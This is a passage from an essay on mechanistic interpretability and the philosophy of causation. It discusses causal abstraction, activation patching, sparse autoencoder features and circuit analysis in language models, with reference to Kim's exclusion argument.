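A sceptic can reply that if "it predicts the next token" is compatible with both hypotheses, it supports neither, so the sceptic's case doesn't depend on it. A thermostat's wiring is compatible with its wanting the room to be warm, but that is no reason to think it wants anything. Someone who says that a model reasons or believes still needs evidence that it does.

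Grzankowski and colleagues also support this by arguing that if something converses coherently and seems to have a view of the world, we should treat it as having a mind until somebody gives us a reason not to. They accept that such reasons can exist, as when a user attributes thoughts to ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's very simple early chatbot. A sceptic will answer that training on human text is already a reason for doubt, because it makes a model sound like a person whether or not it has anything like a person's thoughts. This objection weakens the evidence from conversation, but it doesn't refute the claim that the model has beliefs.

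Some sceptics also argue that models lack something necessary for understanding. Bender and colleagues held that a model's text has no communicative intent behind it, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. This argument doesn't depend on explanations competing, so the point about levels doesn't answer it. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a model may learn to represent people's intentions from text, or from later training on human preferences, and that nobody yet knows which conditions understanding requires.

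Millière and Buckner describe a more sophisticated sceptic, who accepts that models do more than repeat their training text but thinks they succeed mainly on cases close to their training examples. The evidence is that small changes to a task can make performance collapse. In an old riddle, a surgeon refuses to operate on a boy because "that boy is my son", although the boy's father has just died in a car crash. The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Grzankowski and colleagues report that language models still gave this answer when the story was changed so that the mother had died. They also report a 2024 example from Riley Goodside in which the answer was the same even though the story stressed that the surgeon was male.

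Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to a mistake people make when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Many answer "two", though the ark was Noah's, and nobody concludes that they can't reason. So a single failure doesn't show that an ability is missing, and Yetman argues that success doesn't show that it is present either. He imagines a driver, Maha, who has to collect her children from school by a route she has never taken. If she arrives, she may have used a map, tried every road, or known that taking every second right turn leads to the school. If she doesn't arrive, she may have had a good map but found the roads closed. To find out whether she used a map, we would have to know what she did on the way and whether she would have driven somewhere else if the map had been different.

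## How one causal model can be a faithful simplification of another

We can test whether a network follows an algorithm much as we would test whether Maha used a map. If the network follows the algorithm, changing one step of the algorithm and making the matching change inside the network should give the same answer in both. *Causal abstraction* is a theory of when two models match in this way, and we can use it to check whether the small network really works by comparing the pairs.

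### Two causal models

A *causal model* consists of variables, each with a range of possible values, and a rule for each variable that gives its value in terms of other variables. The small network is a causal model with thirteen variables: the four inputs, the eight hidden units and Y. Its rules are the sums given earlier, followed by ReLU.

The algorithm is a causal model with seven variables. Four are the inputs, and the other three are *First*, *Second* and *Answer*. *First* is "same" if x1 and x2 are equal and "different" if they aren't, and *Second* does the same for x3 and x4. *Answer* is "yes" if *First* and *Second* have the same value and "no" otherwise.

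We *run* a model by computing all its values from the inputs. We *intervene* on a variable by replacing its rule with a fixed value and leaving the other rules alone. For example, on the input (1,0,1,1), *First* is "different", *Second* is "same" and *Answer* is "no". If we set *Second* to "different", it no longer depends on x3 and x4, but *Answer* still follows its usual rule and becomes "yes". Giving a model an input is also an intervention, because it sets the input variables.

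### The condition for a match

Let L be the lower-level model, here the network, and H the higher-level one, here the algorithm. H is an *exact transformation* of L if this equation holds for every intervention i that the translation covers:

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

L_i is the network after intervention i, and Run gives the resulting value of every variable. The function τ (tau) translates the network's values into values of the algorithm's variables, and ω (omega) translates an intervention on the network into one on the algorithm.

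We can find out what an intervention does to *Answer* in two ways. On the left of the equation, we intervene on the network, run it and translate the results. On the right, we translate the intervention, apply it to the algorithm and run that. The equation requires both to give the same values for *First*, *Second* and *Answer*. The two models then match under the covered interventions as well as on an ordinary run.

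Paul Rubenstein and colleagues introduced this condition in 2017, and *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) extended it to a wider class of interventions. Some changes to the network, such as setting h1 but not h2, or setting g3 alone, don't correspond to setting any variable of the algorithm, so ω leaves them out.

### Grouping variables and ignoring distinctions

In a *constructive abstraction*, each higher-level variable has a separate group of lower-level variables, and a rule determines its value from the values in that group. In the small network, h1 and h2 form the group for *First*, which has the value "same" if they are equal. Units h3 and h4 form the group for *Second*, and Y alone determines *Answer*. The inputs of the two models correspond one to one.

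Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues show that we can always build such a simplification in three steps. First, we drop the variables that belong to no group (here, g1 to g4). Next, we combine each group into one variable, so h1 and h2 become a single variable with values such as (1,0). Finally, we merge values, so (1,0) and (0,1) both count as "different". Geiger and colleagues connect merging values to Yablo's idea of proportionality.

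Checking nine cases shows that the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the small network. With inputs of 0 and 1, each hidden pair can be (0,0), (1,0) or (0,1), so the two pairs have nine combinations, and everything later in the network depends only on these pairs. Y is 0.01 when exactly one of the pairs is (0,0), and 0 otherwise, which matches the algorithm's answer in all nine cases. For the larger hand-made network, which takes three shapes instead of two numbers, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues provide code that checks the match. There are more than half a million ways to replace both comparisons in that network with values from other runs.

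The rule for *First* needs one restriction, because setting h1 and h2 both to 1 by hand can produce a "no" even though they are equal. Geiger, Harding and Icard avoid this by allowing only interventions that produce states the network reaches on some input. No input makes h1 and h2 both positive, so (1,1) has no translation. The algorithm is therefore faithful to the states the network can reach by itself, but doesn't cover every state that someone could force on it.

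### Copying a hidden pair from another run

Researchers usually test whether an algorithm matches a network by copying values from one run to another. They run the network on a *base* input and on a *source* input, then run the base again with some of its internal values replaced by those from the source. This is an *interchange intervention*, which people who study language models often call *activation patching*. Researchers then make the matching replacement in the algorithm and compare its answer with the network's.

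Take (1,0,1,1) as the base. For the source we need an input whose first pair matches, such as (1,1,1,0).

| | Base (1,0,1,1) | Source (1,1,1,0) | Base with the source's h1 and h2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1, h2 | (1,0) | (0,0) | (0,0) |
| h3, h4 | (0,0) | (1,0) | (0,0) |
| Y | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Network's answer | "No" | "No" | "Yes" |
| *First* | Different | Same | Same |
| *Second* | Same | Different | Same |
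| Algorithm's answer | "No" | "No" | "Yes" |

Both the network and the algorithm now output "yes". Neither did so on the base or the source, so copying the values can't simply have transferred the source's output.

An algorithm can give the right answer on all sixteen inputs and still fail this test. Geiger and colleagues describe one that checks whether the first pair matches but never uses the result, and instead computes the answer directly from all four inputs. If h1 and h2 held that unused comparison, the answer would still be "no" after copying them from the source. The network's answer changes to "yes", so it doesn't work this way. No ordinary input could have shown this, because the two algorithms give different answers only when someone intervenes.

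Another algorithm might store the value of x1 and do everything else in the last step. Here we can't even write a rule that reads the stored value from h1 and h2, because h1 and h2 are both 0 whether the first two inputs are both 0 or both 1.

A failed test rules out an algorithm only for a particular choice of groups, since other units might have implemented its steps. More than one algorithm can also pass. An algorithm that computes *First* and then computes the answer directly from *First*, x3 and x4 passes, as does one that contains only the inputs and the answer. Both are less detailed versions of the three-step algorithm, and all three are true of the network.

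### Changing the variables first

Sometimes no grouping of units works, even though the network does follow the algorithm. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* gives the example of a network that takes two inputs and answers "true" only if both are 1. With rounded weights, its two hidden units are:

- u1 = 0.94 × x1 − 0.34 × x2
- u2 = 0.34 × x1 + 0.94 × x2

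The network outputs "true" if u1 + u2 is more than 1.8. When both inputs are 1, the sum is 0.60 + 1.28 = 1.88. For every other combination of inputs, it is less than 1.8.

Suppose we think u1 stores the first input and u2 stores the second. On the base input (0,1), u1 is −0.34 and u2 is 0.94. We replace u1 with its value from a run on (1,1), which is 0.60. If u1 stored the first input, the network would now give the same answer as it does for (1,1). But 0.60 + 0.94 is only 1.54, so the answer stays "false".

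The hypothesis fails because each unit mixes the two inputs, but we can recover each input by combining the units. The combination 0.94 × u1 + 0.34 × u2 always equals x1, and 0.94 × u2 − 0.34 × u1 always equals x2. If we copy the value of the first combination and then convert back to unit values, we get 0.60 and 1.28, and the network outputs "true", as it should.

Geometrically, these combinations are the directions we get by rotating the axes of the activation space by 20 degrees. This rotation is a simple case of *translation*, which redescribes a model with new variables. Each set of old values corresponds to exactly one set of new values, and vice versa, so no information is lost. A constructive abstraction can then group the new variables. Geiger, Harding and Icard call the two steps together *abstraction-under-translation*.

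### The equality experiment

Nobody chooses the weights of a trained network to fit an algorithm, so whether the network will match one is an open question. Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues (2020), in *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks*, found that networks could learn to judge whether two objects were the same, including objects outside their training examples. Networks trained only on single pairs could then solve the task with two pairs. These results concern the networks' answers and don't show how the networks arrived at them.

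*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* describes a three-layer network trained on the task with two pairs, using a random list of numbers to represent each object. The network answered perfectly, including on objects that were not in its training data. The researchers then compared its internal workings with three algorithms that solve the task: the full three-step one, one that compares only the first pair before the final step, and one that stores only which object came first.

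They scored each algorithm by its *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of interchange interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. With two possible answers, guessing would score about 0.5. They first searched for a match among groups of units. They also used a new method, *distributed alignment search*, which learns a rotation of the activation space without changing the network's weights. Finally, they took the unit-by-unit match closest to the learned rotation. The table gives scores for the first layer, with the rotation learned on a layer of 16 units.

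| What the algorithm computes before its final step | Search among groups of units | Units closest to the rotation | Learned rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | 0.60 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Whether the first pair matches | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Which object came first | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.52 |

Anyone who looked only at groups of units would have rejected the three-step algorithm, but after the rotation it matched the network on every intervention. This perfect score used eight directions for each comparison, which together fill the layer, but two directions for each still gave 0.97. In a layer of 32 units, the algorithm that compares only the first pair also reached 0.99, as expected if it is a less detailed version of the same algorithm.

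The algorithm that stores the first object stayed near 0.5. The researchers also looked for the first object's identity in the directions that represented whether the first pair matched, and got a score of 0.51. So those directions seem to encode whether the two objects match, but not which objects they are.

In the second and third layers, the three-step algorithm scored only 0.57 and 0.50. A likely reason is that the network had already combined the two comparisons by then, as g1 and g2 do in the small network.

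These scores are the best of three attempts at learning the rotation, and the researchers measured them on the same data they used to learn it. A flexible enough search might also find a match that the network never learned. To check this, the researchers ran the search on untrained networks with random weights. It found no match in small networks, but the score rose when the hidden layer was many times larger than the sixteen-number input. The trained networks had layers of 16 and 32 units, so this is a minor concern for them but a greater one for large models.

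### What a perfect score can miss

A second experiment in the same paper shows why a perfect score needs further checking. The researchers trained BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and then tested it. The two sentences in each example differed by one word. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies that he is talking to someone in a car, because a taxi is a car. Adding "not" to both sentences reverses the direction of the implication.

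BERT perfectly matched an algorithm that records whether the sentences contain a negation and whether the first word implies the second. But the directions that seemed to represent the relation between the words could be split almost perfectly into two sets, one for each word. That part of the network stored "taxi" and "car", and BERT computed the relation between them later. Both the match and this finer description are correct, but someone who stopped at the match would have been wrong about where BERT compares the words.

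In an Alignment Forum post comparing several tests of explanations, Erik points out that interchange interventions compare only the final answers, whereas exact transformation also requires the intermediate variables to match. Suppose we add a step to the algorithm that checks whether x1 equals x3, but nothing uses the result. If a network has a spare unit whose value no other unit uses, we can pair it with this step. Copying the spare unit's value never changes the answer, so the pairing gets a perfect score even if the unit has nothing to do with x1 and x3.

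One of the other tests, Redwood Research's *causal scrubbing*, makes only the replacements that shouldn't matter if the explanation is right, such as putting (0,1) in place of (1,0), and checks that the output stays the same. According to Erik, each of these tests accepts some explanations that another rejects.

### Later uses of the method

Geiger, Harding and Icard recount that by 2025 researchers had used these ideas to look for the internal variables behind arithmetic, factual recall, sentiment and syntax in language models. Most of this work assumes that a rotation or another linear change of variables is enough to find them. Small networks trained to repeat a sequence are a known exception, because they can use a direction to represent which symbol appeared and the size of the activity along that direction to represent its place in the sequence. As of 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew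 of no variable stored non-linearly in a large pretrained language model.

They also report that Jing Huang and colleagues used variables found this way to predict what a model would do on unfamiliar versions of a task. For example, a model that can judge whether a price lies between two numbers might be tested with a price in Turkish lira. Roughly, models got the answer right when they handled the new input with an algorithm they already used. Successful predictions of this kind are better evidence that an algorithm describes how a model works than a high score on the examples used to find the algorithm.

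The same interventions can shape a network during training. In an example from the Stanford AI Lab, the goal is for a network to add three numbers by summing the first two and then adding the third. The network is given 1, 3 and 5, but the state meant to hold the first sum is replaced with the one from a run on 4, 5 and 6. Training then rewards the answer 14, which is 4 + 5 from the second run plus 5 from the first. If this succeeds, the match exists because developers trained the network to have it, much as the match in the hand-made network exists by design.

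### No computation without abstraction

Philosophers have long asked what it takes for a physical system to carry out a computation. A system could look up the right answers, so giving them isn't enough. Geiger, Harding and Icard propose a principle they call "No Computation without Abstraction": a system implements an algorithm only if the algorithm is an abstraction-under-translation of the system.

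They present the principle as a necessary condition, so there may be others. Some philosophers think a computation must also involve representations, which the principle doesn't mention. It also doesn't limit how strange a translation can be.

The algorithm that ignored its first comparison shows why this matters. It has one variable for whether the first pair matches and another for the answer, which it works out separately. We can combine these into a new variable that is "same" when the first pair matches and the answer is "yes", or when the first pair differs and the answer is "no". On an ordinary run, this variable indicates whether the second pair matches. Rewritten with this variable, the model becomes the three-step algorithm, even though it failed the test when treated as a separate algorithm.

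However, to change the first comparison in the translated model, we have to rewrite the rule by which the original model computes its answer, not just set a value. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge the intuition that such a system doesn't really follow the three-step algorithm. They are still inclined to count the condition as sufficient too, even though Sutter and colleagues have proved that, if any translation is allowed, nearly any network that solves a task meets the condition for every suitable algorithm.

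### What Kim could accept

The equation answers part of the question about levels for the small network, which needs no translation. The network and the algorithm are different models with different variables, but they agree about every matched intervention. If the description of the network is correct, the algorithm is also correct about those interventions. Accepting the first explanation therefore commits us to accepting the second, whereas accepting one of two competing explanations gives us reason to reject the other. We can use either model to work out what the network would have output if its first comparison had come out the other way, so the explanations don't avoid conflict by answering different questions.

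But Kim could accept all of this and still deny that *First* causes anything. The function ω maps an intervention on h1 and h2 to an intervention on *First*, so the equation would also hold if the algorithm only summarized what the units cause. *First* is a cause on Woodward's account, but someone who thinks of causation as production can accept the equation without accepting that *First* is a cause.

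The theory does show more exactly where Kim and his opponents disagree. Kim has no reason to object to dropping g1 to g4, since that only leaves out links in a causal chain. Combining h1 and h2 into one variable is harmless too, because the state (1,0) of the pair is a micro-based property. The dispute begins when we merge (1,0) and (0,1) into "different". The equation guarantees that this merger discards nothing that matters to the answer, but Kim and his critics disagreed from the start about whether the merged value is a property with causal power of its own.

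Translation raises no such dispute when it is only a rotation. The values of a layer's units fix its values along the rotated directions, and vice versa, so neither set is at a lower level than the other. If they were distinct causes, the exclusion principle would give us no way to tell which one excludes the other. It is more natural to treat them as one state described with two sets of axes, just as a town's position is the same whether we measure it from true north or magnetic north. A single direction captures only part of that state, as does a single unit. So needing a rotation to find the three-step algorithm in the trained network doesn't make the algorithm any less real there. If *First* loses its causal power in that network, it does so because many states of the layer count as "different", which is the same reason as in the small network.

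## Whether features and circuits can coexist without being identical

For the equality task, researchers had three algorithms in mind before they looked inside the network. They rarely have such clear hypotheses about a large language model, so they often begin by searching for features and circuits. Both describe the same activations, and a circuit can be made of features. But a feature's relation to its circuit differs from its relation to the activations that carry it, so a reply to Kim that works for one relation may not work for the other.

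### Two meanings of "feature"

Researchers use "feature" both for something inside a network and for something in the world. The blog post *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* gives examples from two influential papers. In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues wrote that weights connect features, which must then be inside the network, but in the same paper they wrote about neurons that recognize dog-related features, which are in the picture. In 2022, Nelson Elhage and colleagues mostly used the word for things in the picture, such as the colour red, but they also used it for curve detectors, which are inside the network.

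Philosophers avoid this confusion by separating the *vehicle* of a representation, the internal thing that does the representing, from its content. On a map, the lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, credit Williams with making this point about neural networks in 2024. They use it to separate the question of what a model represents, such as how things in the world cause one another or only how words go together, from the question of which neurons or directions carry that content.

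Only the vehicle, such as the pair h3 and h4 in the small network, takes part in the arithmetic, so Kim's question applies first to vehicles. Content raises the further problem of the pocket calculator.

Researchers have counted several kinds of thing as vehicles:

| Candidate | Example |
|---|---|
| A single neuron | A unit in an image classifier that responds to vertical edges |
| A direction | The combination of units that controls refusal |
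| A subspace | Several directions taken together |
| A dictionary element | One of thousands of directions that a sparse autoencoder has learned |
| A circuit node | An attention head or a dictionary element, as a box in a circuit diagram |

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define a feature as a subspace and treat whether the subspace means anything as a separate question. Hu and colleagues add patterns across whole populations of units, as well as the paths that activity follows over time. They consider these approaches compatible because each describes the computation at a different scale or in a different form.

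### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, much simpler network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It learns a *dictionary* of directions, usually many more than the layer has units, and tries to rebuild each set of activations from only a few of them. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write the two steps as:

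f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Here x is the list of activations in one layer. The first step gives every feature in the dictionary a score, and the function σ sets most of the scores to 0. The second step multiplies each feature's direction by its score and adds the results to get x̂, a reconstruction of x. Training adjusts the weights W and the constants b to make the reconstruction accurate. It also either penalizes the use of many features or allows only a fixed number to be active at once.

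Suppose a layer has two units with activations (3,4), and the dictionary contains the directions A = (1,0), B = (0,1) and C = (0.6,0.8). Both 3A + 4B and 5C give exactly (3,4), so the two descriptions fit the activations equally well. If the penalty is the sum of the scores, it is 7 for the first and 5 for the second, so training favours C because of the penalty.

To work out what a feature represents, researchers read the passages of text on which it is active, or have a language model read them and write a description. Joshi and colleagues warn that even if the description predicts when the feature is active, the feature may not affect the output. They also warn that a dictionary that reconstructs the activations well may not be the only one that does.

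### How researchers find a circuit

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) defines a circuit as the smallest subgraph of a model that is *faithful* to the model's behaviour on a task. In one task, the model should complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In a second version, Mary gives the drink, so the right answer is "John".

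To test a proposed circuit, researchers run the model on the first sentence but replace the activations on every connection outside the circuit with those from the second sentence. If the model still answers "Mary", the circuit is faithful. This test is hard to pass because a circuit often contains less than 5% of the model's connections, and the rest now carry information that favours "John".

Tigges and colleagues studied many versions of their models, so testing every connection separately would have taken too long. They instead estimated each connection's effect from how sensitive the output was to small changes in that connection, then looked for the smallest set of connections with high estimated effects that gave at least 80% of the whole model's performance. A circuit found this way may omit parts responsible for up to a fifth of the performance, and Tigges and colleagues say nobody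 has a definitive way to check that a circuit is complete. Joshi and colleagues add that a successful ablation shows that the circuit matters on the prompts tested but doesn't rule out that the computation also happens elsewhere.

### One verb described both ways

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) combined the two methods by building circuits out of dictionary features. They trained sparse autoencoders throughout Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters. In one task, the model is given "The athlete that the managers like" and must assign a higher probability to "does" than to "do". The verb must agree with "athlete", even though "managers" is closer.

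For each feature, they estimated how much the model's preference would change under an interchange intervention that used a version of the sentence about "athletes" as the source. They call this change the feature's *indirect effect*. If changing one feature reduced the model's preference for "does" from 2 to 1.5 on some scale, that feature's indirect effect would be 0.5. They kept the features with effects above a threshold and chose the connections between them in the same way.

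Sparse autoencoders never reconstruct activations perfectly. In Pythia-70M, the errors made up 1% to 15% of the variance. Marks and colleagues included the errors in the circuit as extra nodes, so the features and errors together add up to the model's real activations. Their circuits therefore describe the model itself, though nobody has interpreted the error nodes.

This is different from an *attribution graph*, the kind of circuit diagram Anthropic introduced in its 2025 work on circuit tracing. An attribution graph first describes a replacement model, in which learned features stand in for some of the original model's parts. To apply the graph to the original model, researchers need further evidence that the two models work the same way.

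Marks and colleagues scored each circuit by setting everything outside it to its average value. A score of 1 means the circuit performs as well as the whole model, and 0 means it does no better than a model with every part set to its average. Across four kinds of sentence, fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the performance, whereas explaining half of it with neurons took about 1,500.

That comparison favours features, partly because an error node can contain far more information than a neuron. When Marks and colleagues removed the errors from the running total that passes through the model, performance dropped severely. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) claims that circuits made of neurons can also be sparse, so features' advantage may depend on how researchers look for the circuit.

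They set a high threshold so that the circuit would have few enough nodes to label by hand. The resulting circuit for the sentence about the athlete has 86 nodes and contains two pathways. In the first, some features detect whether the main subject is singular or plural, and later features promote verbs of the matching form. The second begins the same way but uses features that mark phrase boundaries to carry the subject's number to the end of the clause.

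We can explain why the model preferred "does" by saying that features for a singular subject were active, or by tracing the connections through which those features affected the verb. Both explanations can be true, and the second includes the first. But this circuit scored only 0.21, so the pathways that people can read in the diagram account for about a fifth of the model's performance on such sentences.

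### Parts, realizers and algorithms

The singular-subject feature is part of the circuit, so the two aren't identical. Kim's argument doesn't rule out explanations that cite either one, because he always allowed two explanations when one cites part of a cause or an earlier link in the chain. The same feature can also belong to several circuits. Marks and colleagues found that the circuit for the "athlete" example overlapped considerably with the one for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars", where a different kind of phrase separates the subject from the verb.

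Kim might also accept the whole circuit as a cause, since he thinks an arrangement of parts keeps its causal power. But his definition of a micro-based property requires parts that don't overlap. Attention heads are separate components, so a circuit of heads meets this condition. Dictionary features in one layer are usually different combinations of the same units, so a circuit of features doesn't clearly meet it. Kim could treat the layer's units as the parts instead, but then the circuit's causal power belongs to a structure of units, and the features are only a way of describing that structure.

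A feature and the activations that carry it are related differently, because the activations *realize* the feature. Suppose feature C's score is 0.6 times the first activation plus 0.8 times the second. The activations (3, 4) and (4, 3.25) then both give C a score of 5. That score has more than one realizer, just as *the first pair differs* does, so the exclusion problem does arise here.

In the small network, g1 to g4 added h1 and h2 together, but in a language model the autoencoder computes the score of 5, and the model itself may not. The score supervenes on the activations only if we hold the dictionary fixed. C is a cause only if later parts of the model respond to changes along its direction, and indirect effects like those Marks and colleagues estimated are evidence that they do.

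The third relation, between a circuit and the algorithm it carries out, is causal abstraction. Marks and colleagues say that their circuit shows an interpretable algorithm. They inferred the algorithm from the features' labels, whereas Geiger and colleagues make matching changes in the circuit and the algorithm. The circuit, with a score of 0.21, is also far from determining the model's answer, so the algorithm is at best a simplification of part of what the model does.

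| Pair | Relation | Where Kim's argument applies |
|---|---|---|
| A feature and its circuit | Part and whole | It doesn't, because Kim accepts partial causes and links in a chain |
| A feature and the activations carrying it | Realization, and perhaps constitution | To the feature, because its realizer is present at the same time |
| A circuit and its algorithm | Causal abstraction | To any step of the algorithm that treats several states of the circuit as one |
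| A feature and its content | Representation | To the content, even if the feature is a cause |

No single reply to Kim covers all four rows. Pereboom's view that constitution prevents competition fits a feature and its activations best, but it doesn't fit an algorithm, because an algorithm isn't made of attention heads. Yablo's determinable-determinate relation is hard to apply to features, because the activations of one layer carry many of them at once. Woodward's theory of causes as points of intervention comes closest to covering every row, but in the second and third rows it needs either an exemption for realizers or Weslake's separate models. Two features in different layers can appear in one model without special treatment.

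The last row is a problem for all of these replies, even though knowing the content of features can be very useful to researchers. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. On a balanced set of biographies, it identified the profession 61.9% of the time, while its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time. They found 67 features that explained its answers, examined what each one responded to, and judged 55 irrelevant to the task. After they ablated those 55, accuracy on profession rose to 88.5% and the match with gender fell to 54.0%, close to chance.

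The researchers used the labels to choose which features to remove. But the ablation changed the classifier by removing the features' activity, and the result would have been the same if they had picked the same 55 features at random. So this result doesn't help solve the problem of the calculator.

### Different heads, same algorithm

The activations (3,4) and (4,3.25) are different realizers within one network. Tigges and colleagues looked for different parts doing the same job in different models or at different stages of training, which is more like the case of pain in people and octopuses. They traced circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters over 300 billion tokens of training. One of their four tasks was completing the sentence about John and Mary.

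*Name movers*, the attention heads that copy the correct name to the output, appeared after about 2 to 8 billion tokens in models of different sizes, at about the time the models learned the task or just before. Later in training, some heads performed their function less and others took it over, but Tigges and colleagues found that the overall algorithm stayed the same. The algorithm was also similar in models of very different sizes, though larger models used more components.

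This is good evidence that an algorithm isn't identical to a particular set of heads. But Kim could accept that, because researchers define a name mover by what it does. Under his functional reduction, "the name mover" refers to one head early in training and another later, so each occasion has a single cause.

Whether the algorithm stays the same also depends on how much detail we include. The heads in GPT-2 that suppress a copied name make it do worse on this task, whereas heads of the same type in the Pythia models suppress the wrong name and make them do better. All these models follow the algorithm "find the repeated name and output the other one", but their algorithms differ if we include how they suppress names.

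The evidence is also narrow. Tigges and colleagues chose tasks simple enough for small models, and the Pythia models belong to one family. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023), Merullo and colleagues had found the circuit for this task in GPT-2 Medium, a larger version of the model in which it was first discovered. That circuit and one for a task about coloured objects shared about 78% of their attention heads.

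Shared attention heads contribute to different behaviours, which is the reverse of multiple realizability, but they still show that a circuit isn't identical with a behaviour. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) notes that such results show reuse can happen, but cautions researchers against presuming either reuse or its absence in a new case.

### Features that don't come back

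An autoencoder begins training with random weights, which depend on a *seed*. If its features are really in the model, one would hope to find the same ones with a different seed. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, tested this by training 96 sparse autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, with the same data in the same order. The autoencoders differed only in their seed, and each learned 16,384 features.

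Two features counted as a match if the cosine of the angle between their directions was at least 0.7, which allows an angle of up to about 45 degrees. Two random directions would rarely match by this standard, because in a space with hundreds of dimensions they are nearly always close to a right angle. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52.2% of the features were *stable*, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and 9.8% were *unstable*, reappearing in at most 5%.

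The unstable features were active less often and tended to respond to surface details such as punctuation or word fragments. Removing many of them hardly affected the reconstruction or the model's predictions, while removing far fewer stable features degraded them much more.

Together, however, the unstable features from one run covered almost the same subspace as those from another, so they were not just noise. To see how this could happen, Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in unrelated directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. Autoencoders with different seeds found the 80 nearly every time. They also recovered the plane, but divided it differently in each run, so a feature found there reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

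Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way. Some of the instability comes from the type of autoencoder. Only 0.3% of features were unstable in a version that penalizes high scores instead of keeping a fixed number of features active, but that version reconstructed the activations less accurately.

Hu and colleagues cite these results together with those of Tigges and colleagues as cases in which a higher-level description stays stable while the details change. For Kim's argument, the two cases differ in an important way. The Pythia models had different heads doing the same job, but the 96 autoencoders all described one unchanged model. Its subspace therefore had a single realizer, which the autoencoders described with different sets of directions. As with the rotated axes in the equality experiment, these descriptions can all be accurate,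 and none excludes the others. But someone who finds an unstable feature in one run has little reason to single out that direction as the model's own, and the subspace is a better candidate for the vehicle.

Features seem to match less often between seeds as the dictionary grows. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports that 91.8% of features matched in a dictionary of 512, but only 54.5% in one of 32,768. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), a dictionary of 15 features had a match rate of 93.3%.

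Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their procedure on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. Few features were stable, but automatic descriptions of them could still score highly. A plausible label is therefore not enough to show that a feature reflects something the model has learned.

### One feature or several

Changing the size of the dictionary also changes which features researchers find. In 2023, Trenton Bricken and colleagues found a feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. With a larger dictionary, they found three features instead: one for letters, one for digits, and one for base64 that encoded ordinary text. Researchers call this *feature splitting*.

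If a larger dictionary only divided old features more finely, researchers could treat the two dictionaries as maps at different scales. Leask and colleagues tested whether any dictionary could provide *canonical* units, meaning units that are unique, complete, and impossible to break down further. They trained eight sparse autoencoders on GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 features, and used two more from another model, Gemma 2 2B.

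The researchers tested for completeness by moving features one at a time from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improved, the feature had added information the smaller dictionary lacked. If it got worse, the smaller dictionary already contained much the same information, which the reconstruction now included twice.

They found both kinds. The dictionary of 1,536 features, for example, had a feature for the phrase "make sure" that had no close counterpart in the dictionary of 768. The smaller dictionary's average error rose from 2.70 to 3.29 on text where this feature was active, about twice the increase in the larger dictionary's error. In all, 657 of the 1,536 features had no close match, so the smaller dictionary was missing information as well as detail.

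Leask and colleagues then tested whether features in a large dictionary break down further. The penalty that favoured C over A and B is a reason to expect that they do. A small dictionary might describe a blue square with one feature for blue and another for square, so it needs six features to cover three colours and three shapes. A larger dictionary can have a separate feature for each of the nine combinations and use only one at a time, which lowers the penalty.

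Another sparse autoencoder, trained on the feature directions from a dictionary of 49,152 features, had only 2,304 directions. It rebuilt each feature from an average of about four of them. A feature for Albert Einstein, for example, was made up of directions including scientists, famous people, German and astronomy. When GPT-4o-mini was given descriptions of the directions that made up a feature and asked to pick that feature from five options, it chose correctly 73% of the time.

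This breakdown captured only 55.47% of the variance in the original directions, so "Einstein" may include something that those parts leave out. Leask and colleagues also studied only two language models and didn't include the largest autoencoders. Their results don't rule out canonical units, but they give little reason to think that a sufficiently large dictionary will supply them.

These findings involve two different relations between coarse and fine features. Smaller dictionaries tend to have a feature for mathematical text in general, while larger ones have features for particular kinds of mathematics. Being about algebra is a specific way of being about mathematics, just as being scarlet is a specific way of being red. Being a blue square instead combines a color with a separate property, shape, as being red and round does. So Yablo's relation might hold between the contents of some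 coarse and fine features, but not between those of "blue" and "blue square".

Splitting or combining doesn't show that a feature is unreal, just as (3,4) being equal to both 3A + 4B and 5C doesn't show that either sum is wrong. Williams and colleagues argue that feature splitting looks like a failure only if you expect a single correct way to divide up the network. Leask and colleagues recommend trying dictionaries of several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. A circuit made of dictionary features also depends on which dictionary is chosen. With a smaller dictionary, Marks and colleagues might have found different nodes for the sentence about the athlete, even though the model's weights and activations would have been the same.

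## When two explanations of a network compete

Two dictionaries can divide one layer into different features without either being wrong. But some explanations contradict each other about what the network does, so not every description can be right. It can be hard to tell whether two explanations conflict or only look different, because surprisingly many can pass the usual tests on the same network.

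### Counting the explanations of one network

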